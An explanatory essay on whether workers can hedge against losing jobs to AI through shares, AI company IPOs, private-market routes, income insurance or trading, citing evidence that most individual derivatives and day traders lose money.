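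A bigger limitation for workers is that the index measures AI use, not lost wages. A share with a high AI beta does well when AI use surges, but it hedges a worker's wage only if the surge also reduces that wage. The researchers linked their betas to occupations by looking at which companies and industries employ which workers. Jobs that involve a lot of communication and persuasion tend to be in companies with higher AI betas, while jobs that involve a lot of analysis tend to be in companies with lower ones. Shares in an analyst's employer are therefore more likely to do badly when AI use grows, so they may be a poor hedge for an analyst who fears AI.

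Evidence from before ChatGPT concerns stock market risk rather than the risk of displacement. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists US listed companies employed between 2010 and 2018. They compared this with each company's market beta, which is how much its share price moves when the market moves by 1%. Companies that expanded their AI workforce by one standard deviation more than average saw their beta rise by about 0.05. The increase was 0.08 on good days for the market and 0.04 on bad days.

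These companies' shares therefore rose and fell slightly more than the market, and the difference was larger when the market rose. In an ordinary recession, when jobs disappear and the market falls, they would be a slightly worse hedge than other shares. Babina and colleagues attribute the pattern to companies using AI to develop new products. They found little sign that AI was replacing workers at the time, so their results provide little evidence of how these shares would behave when it does.

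### Who gets the money that employers stop paying

In the first section's example, a company replaced $2 million of wages with a $0.5 million AI service, saving $1.5 million a year. The effect on a displaced worker's shares depends on who ends up with the saving.

Suppose a listed company keeps the savings from replacing workers with AI, and its profit rises from $1 million to $2.5 million. If investors value it at 20 times profit, its shares are worth $50 million instead of $20 million. The advice to hedge by buying shares assumes this case, and there is some evidence for it. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who found that recent productivity gains had mostly gone to profits. It also describes the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation in which output per person grew while wages stagnated.

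Even then, the worker receives the whole gain only if the automation surprised other investors. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that the company would automate. The shares would cost $35 million before anyone lost a job, halfway between $20 million and $50 million. They would rise 43% when the jobs went, instead of 150%, and would fall 43% if the automation failed. A worker who is certain that AI will take jobs, but no more certain than the market, has no reason to expect an unusually high return.

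Competition could instead force the company to pass the saving to consumers through lower prices, which would leave its shares worth no more than before. Frank Flight argues in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, that productivity gains usually spread this way, since lower prices raise what people can afford. According to the CHRO Association's *The Blog Post That Rattled Wall Street*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and claims that prices would fall as fast as wages.

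That may be true of the average person, but it doesn't help displaced workers much, because lower prices benefit all the company's customers, few of whom worked there. Someone whose pay drops from $50,000 to $30,000 needs prices to fall by 40% to be no worse off, and their shares don't help. An index fund might even lose value if competition also reduces the profits that companies earned before AI arrived.

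Private or foreign companies may keep the saving. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Drifting apart* that much of the growth in the stock market's total value comes from new companies joining it. The gains from creating those companies go to a small part of the population, while shareholders in existing companies bear the risk that the newcomers will displace the companies they own. If an unlisted AI start-up takes the example company's customers, the start-up's founders get rich, the example company's staff lose their jobs, and the index fund holds shares in the example company but not in the start-up. How much of this risk the public can avoid depends on which AI companies it can buy shares in.

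Workers outside the countries that develop AI face the same problem when choosing between stock markets. If an American AI system takes over an Indian programmer's work, the programmer loses income, and Indian software companies may lose contracts too. Owning shares in those companies would make the programmer's loss worse, while owning foreign AI shares might offset it. If the rupee also fell by 18% against the dollar, shares priced in dollars would be worth 22% more in rupees even if their dollar price stayed the same.

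An AI bust is the worst case for someone who holds AI shares as a hedge. If AI earns too little to repay what companies have spent on it, share prices fall, AI companies dismiss staff and construction of data centres slows. Citadel Securities put US AI investment at $650 billion in February 2026, about 2% of the economy, and linked data-centre building to a rise in construction hiring. The economist Marco Annunziata thinks investors' real worry is that AI may pay off too slowly to justify the money going into it. Workers laid off in a bust would not have been displaced by AI, but they would lose their wages and savings together. Lango expects a bust to speed up displacement as well, by making AI cheaper. If so, people could be losing work to AI for years after their shares had crashed.

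AI shares and jobs can move in the same direction. On 1 December 2026, AI shares rose (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), and the US government reported 7.7 million job openings, the most since May 2024. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target. Also on 4 December, the government announced that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding 144,000 in October.

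Two days of price movements are very weak evidence, especially as news about particular companies explains most of them. Unemployment also fell to 4.0% in November, partly because people left the workforce. The episode does show the difference between AI shares and a broader holding. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported during trading on 4 December that the index was down 1.2% even though most US shares were rising.

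### When displacement itself lowers share prices

Shares could also fall because AI succeeds. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published by the investment research firm CitriniResearch on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026.

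The scenario begins much as people who advise buying shares expect. Companies replace office workers with AI, their profits grow, and their share prices rise. The companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. But the dismissed workers were well paid, and the best-paid 10% of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so companies that sell to consumers begin to lose sales. Those companies respond by cutting more staff.

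AI also destroys profits directly in the scenario. A company that charges for software per user loses 15% of its licences when its customers cut 15% of their staff. AI systems that compare every price wipe out the margins of delivery apps, travel sites and insurers, which had relied on customers not shopping around. Software companies default on their loans, the market crashes in November 2027, and people with good credit records start to struggle to pay their mortgages. CitriniResearch thinks a full mortgage crisis could take the total fall in share prices to 57%.

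In the memo's scenario, labour's share of the economy falls from 56% to 46% in four years, but share prices still collapse, so a shift of income away from workers is not enough to make shares a good hedge. How much a worker gets from shares depends on when they sell. Someone who loses a job in 2026 can sell near the peak. One product manager in the scenario goes from earning $180,000 to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. If she had put $100,000 into an index fund at the peak, she would have $62,000 left by June 2028. Makers of AI chips and other AI infrastructure hold up well at first, so their shares would be a better hedge than the index for some time, though the memo does not give their prices after the crash.

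Critics mostly attacked the macroeconomics. Flight, writing for Citadel Securities, argues that companies adopt new technologies slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the profitable uses run out. If demand for AI grew as fast as the scenario requires, the price of computing power would rise until some human workers were cheaper. Flight also argues that, by accounting identity, if output rises then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Owners of capital consume a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend or invest it.

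Smith (2026) complains that CitriniResearch uses no explicit model, so readers cannot see why the economy crashes. Smith suggests two ways it might happen, including a financial crisis that starts when companies' business models fail, but considers neither very likely. A column published by the fund manager Fidelity finds it implausible that the wealth AI creates would disappear. But it warns that people's houses and shares both depend on things staying roughly as they are, and recommends spreading money widely.

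The accounting point is correct, but it weakens the scenario less than Flight suggests. It rules out a collapse in total demand while output keeps rising, which is roughly what CitriniResearch describes for 2026. But by the middle of 2027, output in the scenario is falling too, which the point does not rule out. It also does not rule out losses at particular companies. If the owners of AI companies spend their gains on data centres and workers stop going to restaurants, the economy can grow while restaurant shares crash.

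Flight also concedes that if AI could replace nearly all workers at a stable cost, labour's share of income could collapse and capital income would "rise dramatically". The case for owning capital would then be strong, but an ordinary index fund would do well only if its companies received that income.

Investors' reaction to the memo is weak evidence that shares would not rise if AI displaced workers faster. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the memo was partly responsible for a dip in the market that week. If investors had expected faster displacement to benefit their shares, a vivid story about it should not have made them sell.

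The near-term details of the scenario have not come true. In the scenario, US job openings fell below 5.5 million in October 2026, but there were 7.7 million. The interest rate on ten-year government debt was supposed to begin falling from 4.3% to 3.2%, but it was 5.0% on 4 December. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297, well short of the scenario's 8,000, and AI shares had already been falling for months without mass unemployment. None of this tests the central claim that large-scale displacement would eventually drag down share prices, because employers have not yet dismissed office workers on anything like the scale the scenario assumes.

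## Which claims on AI profits the public can buy

Much of an AI developer's revenue goes to the companies that supply its computing power. *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent 55% of it on computing. Anthropic rents most of that computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which buy chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom and memory from Micron. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. The public can buy shares in all of these suppliers, and anyone with a fund that holds the whole US stock market already owns shares in most of them.

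Suppliers to AI developers earn money whichever developer succeeds, which is why Thoelcke presents Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as alternatives to Anthropic's own shares. Both also own more than 5% of Anthropic, but a stake held by a huge company gives that company's shareholders little exposure to the developer. If a company worth $3 trillion owns 5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, the stake makes up 2.5% of the company's value, so the company's shares should rise only about 2.5% if the developer's value doubles.

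### The developers

Until June 2026, the public could buy shares in the largest American AI developers only as part of bigger companies such as Alphabet. Two of the privately held developers have since sold shares to the public for the first time, in initial public offerings (IPOs).

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Valuation | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Listed since June | $1.77 trillion at its IPO | $86.2 billion |
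| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November | About $1.49 trillion at its IPO | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion placed privately |
| OpenAI | Unlisted | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors | $11 billion, reported in November |

The figures for SpaceX and for Anthropic's valuation come from Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Anthropic's offering gave individual investors their first chance to buy a large American AI developer without a search engine or rocket business. They could already invest in advanced AI through Alphabet, which has been public since 2004, and SpaceX, which listed five months before Anthropic. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, therefore overstates the change by saying the offering brought advanced AI to individual investors for the first time.

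For now, most people can own OpenAI only through companies that hold stakes in it, such as Microsoft. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reports. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few were interested, and it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It has reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

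The first shares in new AI companies will go to founders, early employees and venture capital funds, which invest in young companies. According to Gârleanu and colleagues' theory, these are the shares a displaced worker would most need.

### Who bought Anthropic, and when

Before November 2026, nearly all of Anthropic belonged to its founders, staff, venture investors and a few large companies. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion. The bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX held roughly 8% of the company through a 2021 investment. In 2024 the estate raised a reported $884 million by selling shares to institutions, and ordinary savers could not bid.

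Private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Six months later, the IPO valued it at $1.49 trillion, including about $0.1 trillion raised in the offering itself. Excluding that new money, investors who could buy in May gained roughly 40%, while the public had to pay the higher price. Many investors had expected an even higher valuation. Dina cites forecasts of $2 trillion over the summer, before AI shares fell.

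Anthropic (2026) announced that it and its founders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. In October the company was considering reserving up to 20% of the offering for individuals, according to Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026), which quotes an analyst calling such buyers "less sensitive to price". Individuals received about 15%, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That is at most $14 billion of shares, or just under 1% of the company, and less than $100 for each worker in the United States.

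Individuals who missed the offering can buy shares on the Nasdaq at the market price. The shares traded at about $82 on 24 November and above $110 a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*. The offering included only about 6% of the company, and insiders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, though some shares are released earlier. Many index funds weight a company by the shares available for trading rather than by its full value, so they hold little of it at first. More shares should come onto the market by mid-May 2027, which will widen access but could push the price down.

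### A claim on profits without control

Anthropic's October filing separates the right to a share of its profits from the right to run it. The filing creates five classes of share and offers only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Thoelcke describes four:

- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share, but the whole class can never have more than 49.9% of the votes.
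- Class N has no votes. Seven companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of it at the IPO price.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board and has no claim on profits.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders.

Voting control matters even to a worker who buys Class A shares for income. Each share carries the same profits whoever runs the company, but control affects what the company does with those profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profit against the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. In its prospectus, the company asks buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, the board might decide to slow down, cut prices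 or give money away. Some of those choices could help workers, but they would reduce the value of the hedge just when it was meant to pay, and Class A holders could not overrule them.

The shares also offer little of the power that *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts will come from owning capital. A saver with Class A shares can get richer as Anthropic grows without gaining any say in what it builds.

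Even the profits that shareholders can claim are mostly far in the future. Anthropic's adjusted net income in the first half of 2026 was $2.7 billion, so buyers at the IPO paid about 280 times a year's profit at that rate. By June the company had also guaranteed to spend $265.6 billion on computing, over periods of up to 20 years. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. That rise was a gain for the investors who held the notes, which the public could not buy.

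Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, and price cuts on new models cost it about $600 million in revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

### Routes into unlisted companies

US law reserves most sales of unlisted shares for accredited investors. Individuals qualify mainly by earning more than $200,000 a year or having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The rule is meant to protect people who cannot afford to lose the money, but it also excludes most of the workers whom AI might displace.

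Investors who qualify can buy shares from employees and early investors in a secondary sale, in which the company receives none of the money. Many companies must approve any transfer, and some can buy the shares themselves instead. Just before Anthropic's IPO, the broker JonesTrading marketed a block of up to $500 million of Anthropic shares at 3% to 5% above the offer price. Anthropic says it does not recognise transfers it has not approved, so a buyer could pay extra for shares and not be recognised as their owner.

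Sellers often avoid the need for approval by putting the shares into a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold them, and selling interests in it. Each layer adds fees. Suppose someone puts $10,000 into a vehicle that charges 5% upfront, 2% a year for three years and 20% of any gain. If the shares double, the buyer ends up with about $16,700, compared with $20,000 for a direct owner, so fees take a third of the gain.

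Some venture funds accept small investors. The ARK Venture Fund, which the asset manager ARK Invest opened in 2022, has charged about 2.9% a year, while a broad index fund can cost less than 0.1%. A 2.9% annual fee reduces the final value of an investment by about a quarter over ten years. ARK's fund also limits withdrawals, normally buying back up to 5% of its shares each quarter. This is a serious defect in a hedge against unemployment, because holders who lose their jobs in the same wave of displacement would all want their money at once and would have to wait for it.

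Investors in Destiny Tech100 avoid the withdrawal problem because they can sell their shares on the New York Stock Exchange, but the share price can differ greatly from the value of the fund's holdings. When the fund listed in March 2024, its holdings, which included SpaceX and OpenAI, were worth about $5 a share. Within two weeks the shares were trading at about $100. By the summer they had fallen more than four-fifths from that price, so someone who bought at the peak could have been right about AI and still lost most of their money.

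Tokenised shares are digital tokens whose value follows a share. In mid-2025 the broker Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI said the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved them. Such a token is a contract with the broker, so its holder could lose money if the broker becomes insolvent or if the company's objections undo the arrangement behind the token.

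These routes existed because popular companies stayed private, and the IPOs of 2026 have removed the best reason to pay for access to two of the most sought-after companies. For young start-ups, these routes remain the only way for individuals to invest. Most start-ups fail, and small investors rarely see the best ones before professionals do.

### Workers far from the AI companies

South Korean workers can buy shares in two important AI suppliers, the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, on their home exchange, and Taiwanese workers can do the same with TSMC. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Most countries have no comparable listings, so a call-centre worker in the Philippines or a programmer in India has to look abroad for shares that might gain from AI.

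Investing abroad is easiest for people in rich countries. Anthropic opened its IPO to individuals in Europe, Australia and Japan as well as the United States. Governments elsewhere often limit how much money people may send abroad. India's limit of $250,000 a year per resident is generous, but India also caps the total its mutual funds may invest overseas, and most small savers rely on those funds. Chinese residents may change the equivalent of $50,000 a year into foreign currency but may not use it to buy foreign shares directly, so their main legal alternative is official schemes with quotas.

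Taxes also reduce foreign investors' returns. The United States withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreigners, or less where a treaty applies, and can charge estate tax on the value of US shares above $60,000 when a foreign owner dies. Because AI companies pay small dividends or none, the withholding matters less than the limits on access and the cost of changing currency.

### Contracts on wages and jobs

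All of these claims pay when AI companies prosper, which may not be when a worker loses income. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, proposed trading the income itself. *Macro Markets* (1993) describes exchanges where people would buy and sell long-term claims on the income of a country or an occupation. Shiller's device was a perpetual future, a contract with no end date whose two sides settle up regularly. At each settlement the seller pays the buyer:

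(f₁ − f₀) + (d − r × f₀)

Here f₀ and f₁ are the contract's price at the start and end of the period, d is the income recorded by an index, and r is the return on a safe asset. If the sum is negative, the buyer pays the seller. A translator would sell the contract, because sellers gain when income falls.

Suppose one contract tracks a tenth of the average translator's pay, so that d is $5,000 a year, and r is 5%. The contract trades at $100,000. A much better translation system appears, traders expect lower pay from then on, and the price drops to $80,000. Average pay has not yet fallen that year, so the second bracket is zero and a translator who sold the contract receives $20,000. The translator gets this money when job prospects worsen, possibly years before losing the job, whichever company built the system.

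The same contract could ruin the translator, who would owe $20,000 in cash if the price rose to $120,000. Higher expected pay over a career would eventually cover the debt, but the cash would be due before the translator had earned it. Shiller expected most people to use the markets indirectly. *The New Financial Order* (2003) proposes livelihood insurance, in which a worker pays a premium and the policy pays out if an index of income in the worker's occupation falls far enough. The insurer passes the risk on in the market. Because the payout depends on an index, nobody can collect by working less, but a translator who loses every client in a good year for the profession gets nothing.

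Markets like these have struggled even where many people clearly needed protection. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures on US house prices in 2006, using indices that Shiller helped create. Trading stayed thin through the crash that followed, although millions of families had most of their wealth in a house. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank started auctions of options on US economic statistics, including monthly job numbers, in 2002, and the market had closed by the end of the decade. *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (Gürkaynak and Wolfers, 2005) found little sign in the options' prices that anyone paid extra for protection, so traders were apparently betting on the next figure rather than insuring against a bad one.

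### Why the markets stay thin

Insurance against losing work to AI needs a seller who can pay when that happens. AI companies are the natural candidates, because they would be rich in that event and could use the premiums if it never came. But a company short of money for computing power has little reason to tie up cash as security, and it might be selling insurance against its own products. Other investors would charge a lot to cover a loss that hits everyone at once. In Chen's example, a dollar after a sudden jump in AI is worth about 3.2 times as much as one today. At that price, protection against an event with a 0.5% yearly chance costs about 1.6% of the sum insured each year.

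Adverse selection, the tendency of people with the highest risks to buy the most insurance, pushes the price up further. Suppose 100 workers would each lose $20,000 if displaced, and their average risk is 10%. An insurer must charge each of them at least $2,000. If half of them know that their risk is only 2%, most of that half will not pay $2,000 to cover an expected loss of $400. The other half have a risk of 18%, so the premium rises towards $3,600. An occupation-wide index reduces this problem, because knowing about one's own employer reveals little about the whole occupation. But it creates another, because employees of AI companies know what the next model can do before anyone else, and investors will hesitate to trade against them.

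Both sides must also trust how the payout is determined. Translators' average pay could rise during displacement, because the worst-paid may leave the profession first. Shiller proposed building indices from repeated measurements of the same people, which requires detailed records and years of data. It is even harder to establish whether AI caused a particular job loss. Insurers would be unlikely to accept the employer's word, and employers would have reason to deny AI layoffs if admitting them raised their premiums.

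Event contracts avoid this difficulty by using official statistics. They pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and exchanges such as Kalshi in the United States offer them on the unemployment rate. If a contract that pays when unemployment passes 6% costs 10 cents, a worker could insure $20,000 of income for $2,000. If the contract expires without paying out, the worker loses the $2,000 and has to buy again to stay insured, probably at a higher price if the labour market has worsened.

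Contracts on national unemployment would also have missed the losses seen so far, which appear to have fallen mainly on young people in exposed occupations. The US rate was 4.0% in November, so a contract set at 6% would have paid them nothing. There is no established market in the pay of any occupation. To insure a million workers for $20,000 each, the other side would have to set aside up to $20 billion, far more than has been traded on a single employment figure. In practice, a worker can use event contracts to place a small bet on a recession, but not to insure against losing a career's earnings.

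A compulsory public scheme would solve part of this, because workers in safe jobs could not opt out and nobody would need to find a trading partner. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes one that would cover all workers, including freelancers and gig workers. Employees would contribute through payroll and contractors through their quarterly taxes, and companies that use a lot of AI would pay more. Benefits would depend on previous earnings, the chance of finding new work and the retraining needed. Recipients who earned a high income within five years, for example more than $400,000 a year, would repay some of their benefits.

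The repayments would raise little, since few people who lose a job to AI will earn $400,000 soon afterwards. The levy on AI use is more substantial, because it would charge the companies that gain. AI Frontiers concedes that it could discourage adoption, particularly by small businesses. It could also fall on the wrong companies, since one company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone, while another can lose its customers to an AI rival and dismiss everyone without using AI itself. The second company's staff would have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI. A scheme that covered lost pay whatever the cause would remove that requirement, but it would be a larger version of ordinary unemployment insurance.

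## What individuals earn by trading

The third premise is that individuals earn at least the market's return on their investments. Someone who keeps an index fund for years comes close, but workers with small savings may be tempted to trade instead, because a hedge has to be large to replace a wage. Derivatives let them make a large bet with a small sum. These are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. A future commits two sides to trade at a fixed price on a set date. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price before it expires.

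Suppose shares in an AI company cost $100, and an option to buy one at $100 within the next month costs $5. A worker with $1,000 can buy ten shares or 200 options. If the price is $120 when the options expire, the shares have gained $200 and the options $3,000. If it is $104, the shares have gained $40, but the options are worth only $800, so the worker has lost $200 despite being right that the price would rise. If the price hasn't risen, the options are worthless.

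### Derivatives traders in India

India has unusually complete records of how such bets turn out. The country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), collected data from 15 large brokers on 7.86 million people, about 90% of the individuals who traded share derivatives in India. Patankar and Rath (2026) report the results in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, which SEBI released in August.

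Indian statistics count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The dollar figures below use a rate of about ₹84 to the dollar, which CFA Institute's *India's Derivatives Market and Retail Investors* (2025) used for similar conversions. In the year to March 2026:

- 87.7% of individual traders lost money after costs;
- the average result, counting winners as well as losers, was a loss of ₹1.17 lakh, which is ₹117,000 or about $1,400;
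- total net losses were ₹91,685 crore, which is ₹917 billion or about $10.9 billion.

Losses varied widely. About 2.8 million people lost less than ₹10,000 ($120) each, a relatively small amount. But 1.58 million lost more than ₹100,000 each, and they accounted for 90% of the total lost by losing traders. The share of traders who lost money had fallen from 90.9% the year before, but Patankar and Rath warn against reading much into the improvement, because a fifth of the traders had left.

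Traders on low incomes lost more relative to the amount they traded. Those who declared incomes below ₹5 lakh (about $6,000) a year accounted for 43% of turnover and 53% of losses. Their average loss was about ₹103,000, more than a fifth of the group's ₹5 lakh income limit. SEBI had income data for only 55% of the traders, and declared incomes may be out of date or too low, so these figures are less reliable than the others.

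Experience didn't seem to help. In the same year, 87.8% of new traders lost money, as did 87.7% of those who had traded before. Between April and June 2025, individuals lost ₹18,878 crore ($2.2 billion) on options, even though India's main share index rose about 9%. They made ₹2,051 crore ($0.2 billion) on futures.

Results are similar in other countries. Patankar and Rath cite a European review in which 74–89% of individuals' accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which pay out the change in a price. The Australian figure was 68% in 2024. These rates cover different products and periods, so they don't show which country's traders are more skilled.

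### Who received the money

Derivatives trading is close to zero-sum before costs, because one side of a contract gains what the other loses. The Indian exchanges' records cover every trader, so they show who gained and who lost. The table gives profits and losses before costs over the two years to March 2026. Its last column shows how much of each total belongs to traders that used algorithms.

| Group | Profit or loss | Part belonging to users of algorithms |
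|---|---|---|
| Proprietary trading firms | +$10.8 billion | 99% |
| Foreign investors | +$5.4 billion | 99% |
| Other companies and trusts | +$1.7 billion | 76% |
| Mutual funds | +$1.0 billion | 100% |
| Partnerships | +$0.9 billion | 94% |
| Individuals | −$20.3 billion | 30% |

Smaller groups gained the remaining $0.5 billion, so the winners' gains almost exactly match the individuals' losses. Proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, gain partly through speed and more accurate pricing. In the year to March 2026, the ten largest proprietary firms by turnover earned about three-quarters of the group's profit.

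SEBI counts a trader as a user of algorithms if it placed even one algorithmic order in a year, so the 99% figures may include profit from trades placed by hand. But more than half of the proprietary firms placed no algorithmic orders in the year to March 2026, and over the two years firms without such orders earned only about 1% of the group's profit. The label is therefore probably meaningful, although the firms that use algorithms may also simply be larger.

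For individuals, the label includes people whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day, so the 30% does not show how people fare with their own trading software.

The profits also overstate what the winners kept, because they don't subtract brokerage, taxes and exchange fees, or what trading firms pay for staff and computers. Foreign investors may use derivatives to protect shares they own, so a gain on the derivative can offset a loss on the shares. Some of the gains may also have come from market manipulation. In July 2025 SEBI accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indices to profit from options, and made it deposit about $600 million. Jane Street denied wrongdoing and appealed.

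All shareholders can gain when profits grow, but buyers of derivatives, as a group, can gain only what sellers lose, and both sides pay trading costs.

A derivative can still be worth buying if it insures something, just as fire insurance is worth buying even though most homeowners lose money on it in most years. Few Indian traders seem to have bought derivatives as insurance. About 35% of those who traded in the two years owned no shares to protect. In the year to March 2026, 59% of turnover in options on share indices was in contracts that expired the same day, which is too soon to insure someone against losing their career.

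### Trading shares

Trading shares costs people much less than trading derivatives, but those who trade shares most still earn far less than the market returns. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 US households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $26,900 at the market's rate and about $19,100 at the frequent traders' rate.

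Before costs, the frequent traders earned about as much as households that rarely traded, so they were not especially bad at choosing shares. The households that rarely traded earned 18.5% after costs. The frequent traders earned less because of commissions and the spread, which is the gap between the price at which people can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. Commissions have fallen a great deal since the 1990s, so trading as often would probably cost less now. The average household's result was worse than it looks, because the household favoured small, cheap and volatile companies, whose shares would normally be expected to earn more than the market.

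*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses every trade in Taiwan's stock market from 1995 to 1999, so its results don't depend on one broker's customers, who may be unusual. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points. The individuals' losses equalled 2.2% of Taiwan's economic output.

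Costs explain only part of individuals' losses in Taiwan. Virtually all of their trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept the available price to trade immediately. Investors who place them pay the spread and may be trading with someone who knows more about the share. In UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, Barber describes the result as a transfer of wealth from Taiwanese individuals to foreigners.

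The gap between shares and derivatives also appears among the customers of a single firm. Bauer, Cosemans and Eichholtz, in *The Performance and Persistence of Individual Investors*, examined more than 68,000 accounts at a Dutch online broker. The average investor earned less than the risk justified, even before costs, mainly because those who traded derivatives did poorly.

### Trading in place of a job

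A displaced worker might try to replace a salary by day trading, which means buying and selling within the same day. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began to day trade futures on Brazil's main share index between 2013 and 2015. There were 19,646 of them, according to LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?*, and 1,551 persisted for more than 300 days. Of those 1,551, 97% lost money, 1.1% (about 17 people) earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and roughly eight people earned more than a bank teller.

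The 97% figure covers only the 8% of beginners who kept trading. Some of those who stopped may have made a small profit, though people who are losing seem more likely to give up. Chague and colleagues found no evidence that the traders who persisted got better with experience. Even the best of them had an income too unstable for most households to live on. That trader averaged $310 a day, but daily results typically differed from this by about $2,560, so losing more than $2,000 in a day would have been normal.

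Some people do have lasting skill at trading. To separate skill from luck, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, ranked Taiwan's day traders by their results in each year from 1992 to 2006 and then looked at their results the following year. The top 500 went on to earn 0.38% a day after costs, a very large return, while traders with a history of losses lost 0.29% a day. The 0.38% figure assumes that the top 500 paid very low commissions, but they would still have earned 0.24% a day at the legal maximum.

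Some individuals can beat the market by trading, but in an average year only about 4,000 of 450,000 day traders had records good enough to predict a profit in the following year. About 20% of the more active day traders made a profit in any given year. Most of them could not be expected to repeat it, which may help explain why success stories are common even though few traders earn a steady income.

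The success of a skilled minority is a poor reason for a displaced worker to start trading. The best predictor of success in Taiwan was past success, which a beginner doesn't have. Traders also beat the market at other traders' expense, so the members of a profession that lost its work to AI could not all take up trading and win. They would mostly lose money to the 4,000 skilled traders.

### Why people trade at a loss

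In India, 82.1% of futures and options traders lost money before costs in the year to March 2026, and trading costs turned the profits of about 440,000 others into losses, according to Outlook Money's *4.4 Lakh F&O Traders Made Profits In FY26*. Costs averaged about ₹32,000 per trader, roughly a quarter of the average loss, so most of that loss came from the trades themselves.

Barber and Odean think overconfidence explains why people trade so much. Someone who overrates their own judgement sees bargains that a more modest person would not. This fits the American households, who paid for many trades that did nothing to improve their returns. But the households' records don't show how confident anyone was, and some people may simply enjoy trading.

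People also buy what catches their attention. *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, So and Smith, 2023) used records from two American options exchanges from 2010 to early 2021, which covered about a quarter of the country's options trading and identified the type of customer behind each trade. Individuals bought options heavily just before companies announced their earnings, especially when investors expected a large price movement and the media had covered the company. They lost 5–9% of the money they put into options around these announcements, and 10–14% when the expected movements were largest.

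The researchers found three reasons for the losses:

1. Individuals overpaid, because option prices implied larger movements than usually followed.
2. The spread was huge. Around the announcements with the largest expected movements, it cost them another 9% of their investment.
3. They kept the options too long afterwards, while the price continued to fall.

Options are a bad way to act on a correct opinion about AI because their price includes a charge for uncertainty, which disappears once the news is out. A worker who expects a chip designer to announce excellent results can buy an option for $5, see the share price rise from $100 to $103, and find that the option is now worth $4. The total loss over the period was about $3 billion, and the main winners were market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day.

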